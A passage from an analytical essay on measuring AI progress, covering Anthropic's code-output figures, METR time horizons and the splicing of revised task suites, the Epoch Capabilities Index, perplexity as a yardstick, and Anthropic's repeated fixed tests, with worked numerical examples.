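The filing's other figure, that Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions in September, provides a rough check. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of the lines and output was 45 times the old level, people would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. Claude's share of lines would have to be about 98 percent for people to write no more than they used to. That is consistent with "over 90 percent" if the true share is near the top of that range, or if the filing counts contributions, regardless of length, instead of lines.

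An average can also hide large differences between engineers. If nine in ten engineers were still producing 8 times the code and the tenth ran enough agents to produce 378 times, the average would be 45. The simple formula gives an uplift of 2.83 for each of the nine and 19.4 for the tenth, which averages 4.5. Applying the formula to the average of 45 gives 6.7 instead. OpenAI's spending figures show that agent use can be this concentrated, so Anthropic would need to publish the spread of code output as well as the average.

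### Pricing 800 fixes at four years

A company's measured output can rise sharply if it values new work by the time a person would have needed to do it. Claude's 800 fixes, for example, would have taken a person an estimated four years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 8,000 hours, or 10 hours per fix. A team of 48 engineers does four engineer-years of work in a month, so counting the fixes this way would double such a team's measured output for April.

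Anthropic explains that fixing other people's bugs is slow because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in their heads. The four-year figure therefore reflects that difficulty more than the benefit of fewer errors. Using it to measure the benefit repeats the mistake statisticians made when they valued a cheap 1995 computer at the price of 18 houses.

Suppose an engineer spent 80 hours supervising Claude, and Anthropic would have spent at most 1,000 hours of an engineer's time on the whole job. The new-task uplift on the fixes is 8,000/80, or 100, but the gain is only 1,000 minus 80, or 920 hours, which adds 11.5 percent to the team's month. Anthropic hasn't published the supervision time or the maximum it would have spent. The maximum would have to come from managers or from what the company has paid for similar improvements in reliability.

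Even the 8,000 hours may be the wrong comparison, because a person working by hand would not have had to make every fix. If a tenth of the fixes removed nine tenths of the errors, a person could have got most of the benefit in 800 hours. The errors were also in Anthropic's API, the service through which customers' software uses Claude, so reducing them may be worth a great deal to the business but do little to speed up research. Each fix still adds to the measured amount of code per engineer.

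## Time-horizon trends and the replacement of test tasks

Company records are hard to compare over time because staff keep changing what they ask AI to do. METR avoids this problem by giving successive models the same set of test tasks. It reports each model's result as a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But any fixed set of tasks soon becomes too easy for new models, and METR revised its set in January 2026 and again in November. Each revision changes the tasks being measured, so the long-run trend depends on how results from the different sets are linked.

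### From human hours to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, of which 66 are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 are mostly software tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

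Each model then attempts every task several times. The formula METR uses for the chance of success, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on the method's assumptions, is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to the model's passes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes.

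Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of 1-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is 1 hour. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so its 50 percent horizon is √(1 × 16), or 4 hours. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 1 hour, 1 to 1 at 4 hours and 1 to 4 at 16 hours, so β is 1. If a model released eight months later has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every four months. With many models, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons against their release dates.

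A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once.

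### Time Horizon 1.1

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

Time Horizon 1.1, the revised suite of January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR (2026) added 73, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. The tasks it removed or changed were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which accounted for a fairly small share of the changes in the estimates.

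METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had scored on the old suite. It left out others because they were no longer available, would have needed heavily modified tools, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The models had not changed, but the estimated doubling time for those released since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one.

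### Splicing two suites

We can treat METR's revisions as links in a chained index. Suppose model B scores 8 hours on an old suite and 6 hours on a new one. An hour on the new suite then equals 8/6, or about 1.33, hours on the old one. If a later model C scores 18 hours on the new suite, its score on the old scale is 18 × 8/6, or 24 hours.

Without the link, an analyst might compare model B's 8-hour horizon with model C's 18-hour horizon and conclude that the horizon had grown by a factor of 2.25. Both models' scores on the new suite give a factor of 3. If C came out six months after B, the mistake would raise the estimated doubling time from 3.8 months to 5.1.

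The splice assumes that the ratio between the suites would be the same for C as for B. METR's published estimates make it possible to check this for seven models. The last column of the table converts C's 18 hours to the old scale, using each model in turn as the link.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes | New ÷ old | C's 18 hours on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 27.8 |
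| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 | 42.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 | 16.8 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 | 16.3 |

The ratio varies widely between models. Some of the variation is noise, since the confidence interval for a single horizon often extends to half and double the estimate. But both versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new suite, and all five later models scored higher. These differences nearly cancel in the geometric mean of the seven ratios, which is 0.96. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which no single conversion factor could correct for.

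A recent model is a better link between test suites than an old one because its successors are more likely to resemble it, but any single model has its own strengths. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage on the public tasks came from a few optimisation problems in research engineering. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them and thinks it is good at such work. A new suite with more optimisation problems would make Opus 4.6 a misleading link, so averaging over several recent models would be safer.

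METR had no scores on the new task suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 combines their old scores with new scores for later models. This assumes that the three models would have scored the same on both suites. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both trend lines start from the same three points. If those models' scores had fallen as much as GPT-4's did on the new suite, the doubling time between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 would be roughly 5 to 9 percent shorter.

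### Running out of long tasks

The old suite also contained hardly any tasks long enough to confirm Model C's 24 hours on the old scale. METR's actual suite ran short of long tasks in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

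For models whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would have been better. The formula assigns a very low probability to failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent without any change to the tasks.

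The November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and find that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

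The choice of years explains much of the apparent near-doubling in the speed of progress between the original seven months and this estimate. For models released since 2024, the original suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, and Time Horizon 1.1 gave 89 days. Testing for a recent acceleration would require comparing the same years on the same tasks, or splicing the suites.

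Horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This rough estimate compares scores from different suites without a link between them. If a new hour were worth 1.33 old hours, as it was for model B, linking the suites would raise the November 2026 horizon by a third, to 36 hours, but shorten the doubling time by only 8 percent, to 3.9 months.

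### Whose hours?

The human times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and relied on estimates for the rest. According to its analysis, about 80 percent of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to rank there partly because someone overestimated their length. METR's tentative correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

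The people METR times also lack the regular staff's knowledge of the project, though they are professionals with about five years' experience on average. When Kwa and colleagues used some of METR's own pull requests as tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

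In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them.

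If every human time were 2.3 times too long, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. An error that varies with task length would change it. For example, stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Suppose an average professional would need 32 hours for tasks that METR lists at 16, while the one-hour tasks are correct. A rise from 1 to 16 hours over 16 months, or one doubling every four months, would then actually be a rise from 1 to 32 hours, or one doubling every 3.2 months.

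### Horizons on work inside a company

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that the best model in September 2026 had an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate.

However, Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from a capability index, a single score based on many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. METR's highest result in November was almost the same, but at 50 percent success. The 80 percent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon in the original study and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. If those ratios still hold, the best models' 80 percent horizon is between 2.7 and 5.4 hours, and the gap is between 13 and 27 times.

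OpenAI's published success rates also allow a rough comparison at 50 percent. The estimates in this table come from fitting METR's curve to the rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
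| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times October's 2.2 hours. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap between people, with contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates of task length are for someone who already knows the code, and METR's are for someone who doesn't, the two figures may describe much the same ability.

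The growth rates support Naam's view more. The implied 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Two success rates are little data for fitting a curve, and three of the four horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the data. Researchers may also have begun delegating harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. But OpenAI's figures give no evidence that agents became reliable on real work as fast as METR's horizons grew.

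### Work that is hard to score

Nearly all the tasks used to measure the time horizon have answers that a program can check. This makes testing easy, but the checks miss qualities that matter to people who use the result. In *METR Research Update*, a small study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it was, typically because of missing tests, poor formatting or low overall quality.

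A fixed shortfall of this kind would lower the time horizon without changing its trend. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this in 2025. They rated their tasks for messiness, using features such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. The gap could still have widened since then, because AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest where a program can check for success.

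METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on such tasks, too. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

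In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar weakness by testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Designing an evaluation resembles choosing which experiment to run much more than fixing a bug does. If AI companies' staff increasingly spend their time on such choices, a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks measures ability on a shrinking part of the job. A model could reach a horizon of several weeks on that part and still leave researchers with nearly as many decisions as before, or more, because they would have more results to consider.

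### Why a shorter doubling time is not a research speedup

In August 2025, Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with around 210 historically. He concluded that progress was "maybe around 50% faster" by this metric. This is a reasonable description of the trend, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from AI helping researchers. Companies were also using more computing power and much more reinforcement learning, and either could lengthen horizons without anyone working faster.

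Greenblatt's comparison also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is an equally large improvement, and there is evidence against that. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time tasks take humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

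This can reverse a conclusion about which period saw faster progress. On METR's newer suite, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months later, and then to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 after another nine months. The horizon grew more than elevenfold in the first period and a little over fivefold in the second. By Fithian's analysis, the second increase was still probably the larger improvement, because most of the first was in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

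Even if each doubling of the time horizon raised ability by the same amount, it would not raise uplift by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends half the week on four-hour tasks with checkable results and half on other work that AI doesn't help with. As in the earlier delegation example, the researcher spends 45 minutes instructing the AI and checking its work on each attempt, and redoes failed tasks by hand. The table uses METR's formula with β equal to 1 and keeps the mix of tasks fixed.

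| Agent's 50% horizon | Success on a four-hour task | Researcher's average time per task | Uplift for the whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 2.75 hours | 1.19 |
| 8 hours | 67% | 2.08 hours | 1.32 |
| 16 hours | 80% | 1.55 hours | 1.44 |
| 32 hours | 89% | 1.19 hours | 1.54 |
| 64 hours | 94% | 0.99 hours | 1.60 |

The uplift rises by about a third as the horizon grows sixteenfold. It can't exceed 1.68 however long the horizon gets, because the researcher still has to instruct the agent, check its work and do the other half of the job. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the agent would go from the top row to the bottom in a little over 14 months.

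This is an old-task uplift, so it leaves out anything the researcher starts doing because of the better agent. Someone with a 64-hour agent would probably give it whole projects that they would never have started without it, and a time horizon can't measure the value of those projects.

A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people work with the better model. A pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training, run as fast as possible. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This speedup is relative to Opus 4.6, so it excludes whatever that model already contributed. The task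 also has a clear numerical score, and METR had already decided that the script was worth speeding up.

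## Capability indices and repeated fixed tests

METR's time horizon requires every model to attempt the same tasks. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, even when few models have taken the same ones. It gives each model a single score, so anyone can plot the scores against release dates and see whether they start to rise faster. A faster rise is evidence of faster progress only if a one-point gain in 2026 represents as much improvement as a one-point gain in 2023.

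### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The best-known index is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different exams, and assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. None of the three values can be observed directly, so a program searches for the ones that best fit all the known scores at once. METR's formula for time horizons has the same form, with the logarithms of the model's horizon and the task's length in place of *C* and *D*. But METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

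In this made-up example, the oldest and newest models have no benchmark in common.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| 2024 | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| 2025 | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| 2026 | not tested | 73% | 5 |

Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The 2024 and 2025 models then have abilities of 2 and 3. Their scores on the hard benchmark give it a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1, which puts the 2026 model's ability at 5. The 2024 and 2025 models connect the two benchmarks, as an overlapping quarter connects two baskets in a chained index.

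Such a link can be fragile. If the 2025 model had scored 50 percent on the hard benchmark instead of 27 percent, that benchmark would have a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, and the 2026 model's ability would be 3.5. The gain from 2025 to 2026 would shrink from 2 points to half a point, even though the 2026 model's score is unchanged. A single odd score matters less when more models overlap, but the real index has only about 50 benchmarks, and most models have taken fewer than half of them.

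Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On an earlier version, GPT-5 scored 2.7. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores could be meaningful, and a model that scores 160 is not "7 percent better" than one that scores 150.

Anthropic has adapted the method. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. OpenAI also tracks its models with an index, and Kinniment and colleagues model an index for METR, the MCI, alongside their time horizons. Each organisation chooses its own benchmarks, so points on different indices are not equivalent.

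### Testing for a bend

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

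A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight curves by how well they predict. The researchers fitted each curve to data from earlier models, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use outside tools.

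On the first three measures, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. The result held when the researchers interpolated between releases so that a burst of small releases would not look like fast progress. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, however, so the test supports a speedup but does not reliably measure its size.

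WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not trained their models for conditions as restrictive as WeirdML's. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

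### Where to put the breakpoint

Anthropic tested its own index for a bend when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It tried breakpoints at two earlier models.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The scores are the same in both rows. With the later breakpoint, the new slope depends mainly on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, a line through just those two models would have been half as steep.

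Small scoring errors can greatly distort a rate of improvement measured over such a short interval. Suppose a company improves at a constant 15 points a year and releases a model every two months, so each model is 2.5 points better than the last. If one model scores 2 points too low and the next 2 points too high, the measured gain is 6.5 points, or 39 points a year. If the models were a year apart, the same errors would give 19 points a year. Errors of 2 points are realistic, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. Looking at the graph first and then placing the breakpoint just before the largest jump also tends to show an acceleration where there is none.

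Later models were a better test. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and found that it scored only 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic estimated the old trend at 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score could not show whether the next leading model would continue on the steeper line.

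By November, more evidence was available. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and that the pace of progress was the same before and after. He thinks the unreleased models that METR was allowed to plot rule this out. Including the most recent models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

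A mixture of the two explanations also fits. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used Claude to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines, and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. If the old slope was 15.5 points a year, slopes 1.63 and 1.9 times as steep would differ by only about 4 points after a year. That is little more than the width of the interval for o3, so it may take more than a year of new models to tell the two slopes apart.

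The ECI trend also depends on which company's models are plotted. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts begun in 2024, splits the index by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company led the field after its own slope increased, so the growth rate of the industry's best score didn't double twice. An analyst who saw only Anthropic's models would date the acceleration more than a year later than one who saw only OpenAI's, and might look for a different cause.

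### Is every point the same size?

Each of these slopes measures the rate of progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Critics object that no capability score has this property. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar complaint about intelligence tests, where nothing shows that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145.

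Epoch AI's equation treats a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50 to 73 percent. This follows from the equation's S-shaped curve, but other S-shaped curves can also fit benchmark data. The equation also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data would only rank the models, and analysts could stretch or squeeze any part of the scale as long as they kept the order.

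A made-up series shows what this does to a trend. A company tests a new model on the same benchmark every six months.

| Model | Correct answers | Log-odds of a correct answer | Correct answers per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 3.3 | 27 |

Progress slows in the percentage column, where the gains are 25, 15 and 6.4 points. It is steady in log-odds, the scale that Epoch AI's equation uses, and speeds up sharply in the last column. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and converting one into another loses no information.

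Time horizons have the same problem. If every extra hour were an equal gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be larger than all previous AI progress combined. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon avoids this absurdity, but it treats every doubling as an equal gain, which Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks contradicts.

The choice of benchmarks could also bend the trend line. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. They also separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The equation is meant to correct for this difference, but it can do so only if the benchmarks follow the assumed curve. METR's suite has a similar divide between single-step and longer tasks, and models were moving from the first kind to the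 second at about the same time. The ECI and time horizon trends may therefore have bent together in 2024 partly because models had moved on to a new kind of test.

### Replies to the objection

The usual defence is that several measures agree. Epoch AI found a bend in three of four measures built in different ways. This is good evidence against an error specific to one index, but weaker evidence against an error common to all three, since they rely on similar kinds of tasks. The exception, WeirdML, is a single benchmark that does not join older tests to newer ones, so the critics would expect its straight line. A straight line would also be expected under Epoch AI's explanation about training.

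The difference between companies is better evidence against a stretched scale. If the scale were stretched above a certain score, every company's line would bend at that score. OpenAI's line bent at around o1-mini's score of 137. Anthropic's must have passed the same score, but nostalgebraist sees no bend in it until late 2025. No single rescaling would straighten both lines, though new benchmarks that happened to suit one company's models could still explain some of the difference.

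For some decisions, ranking the models is enough, as when a company promises extra security for any model more capable than Mythos Preview. But a promise to act when progress doubles in speed requires an index with equal intervals, or a different measure.

The most complete reply is to convert scores into something people already count, such as hours or money. Suppose one user of the made-up models checks every answer and spends an hour correcting each mistake. With the four models, this user spends 50, 25, 10 and 3.6 hours on corrections per 100 answers, so each new model saves less additional time than the last. Another user needs 20 correct answers in a row and has no chance to fix mistakes. The chance of success is almost zero with the first model, 0.3 percent with the second, 12 percent with the third and 48 percent with the fourth. Progress slows for the first user and accelerates for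 the second, whichever column of the table an analyst prefers. The drawback is that this approach no longer gives a single answer for "AI capability" as a whole.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Another way to avoid the problems of changing benchmarks is to measure something that never saturates. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a yardstick that AI companies could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one half, and the correct fragment after that a probability of one quarter, its log-perplexity is the average of ln 2 and ln 4, or 1.04. Its perplexity is e<sup>1.04</sup>, or 2.83, as if it were guessing among 2.83 equally likely options each time. Researchers usually call log-perplexity the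 pretraining loss, because it measures the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines for METR, which show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

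The ratio is so large mainly because it divides by an earlier rate close to zero, which makes any recovery look dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they are almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the recovery has an ordinary cause, two years of delayed pretraining work arriving at once. The index and the loss also show OpenAI speeding up at different times. Its capability scores began rising faster in 2024 while its loss was almost flat, because the improvement came from later stages of training.

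The measure has changed slightly even though the text is fixed. OpenAI's newer models divide text into fragments differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 fragments and has a total loss of 91, or 0.91 per fragment. A model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 90 fragments has a loss of about 1.01 per fragment, so it appears worse. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

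Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on the capability index. oaoage (2026), in *Anthropic の研究*, a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137.

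Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit. Companies could change their measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. As with the ECI, equal intervals may not represent equal progress. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, but the definition of perplexity doesn't guarantee that another drop of 0.08 would be equally useful.

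### The same test for every model

Anthropic repeats one small research task with every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

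A repeated fixed test keeps the same starting code, goal and checks, so nobody has to link old tasks to new ones or estimate how hard they are. The result is a ratio of running times, so it has a true zero and equal units. Mythos Preview's program runs about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, and that ratio doesn't depend on which other models Anthropic has tested. A person can also do the same task, which gives the trend a fixed point of comparison.

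Even when a test measures running time, a larger speedup can save less time. If the original program took an hour, Opus 4 would cut it to 20 minutes and Mythos Preview to a little over one minute. The first threefold speedup would save 40 minutes, and the further seventeenfold speedup would save only another 19. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it cautions against reading the result as a speedup of real training. Engineers have presumably already removed the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains Claude.

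A fixed test also becomes less relevant as the work changes. If researchers used to spend 5 percent of their time making experiments run faster, doing that part instantly would speed up their work overall by a factor of only 1.05. Other tests stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. Models went from reproducing about 20 percent of the results in CORE-Bench, a benchmark of published research, to nearly all of them in fifteen months.

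Anthropic has another repeated test that is closer to the decisions researchers still make. The company collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's was better 64 percent of the time.

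Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. But the comparison between models uses the same moments, and it shows a much smaller improvement than the speed test does. With so few moments, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 13 points about one time in thirty.

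### Quality without prices

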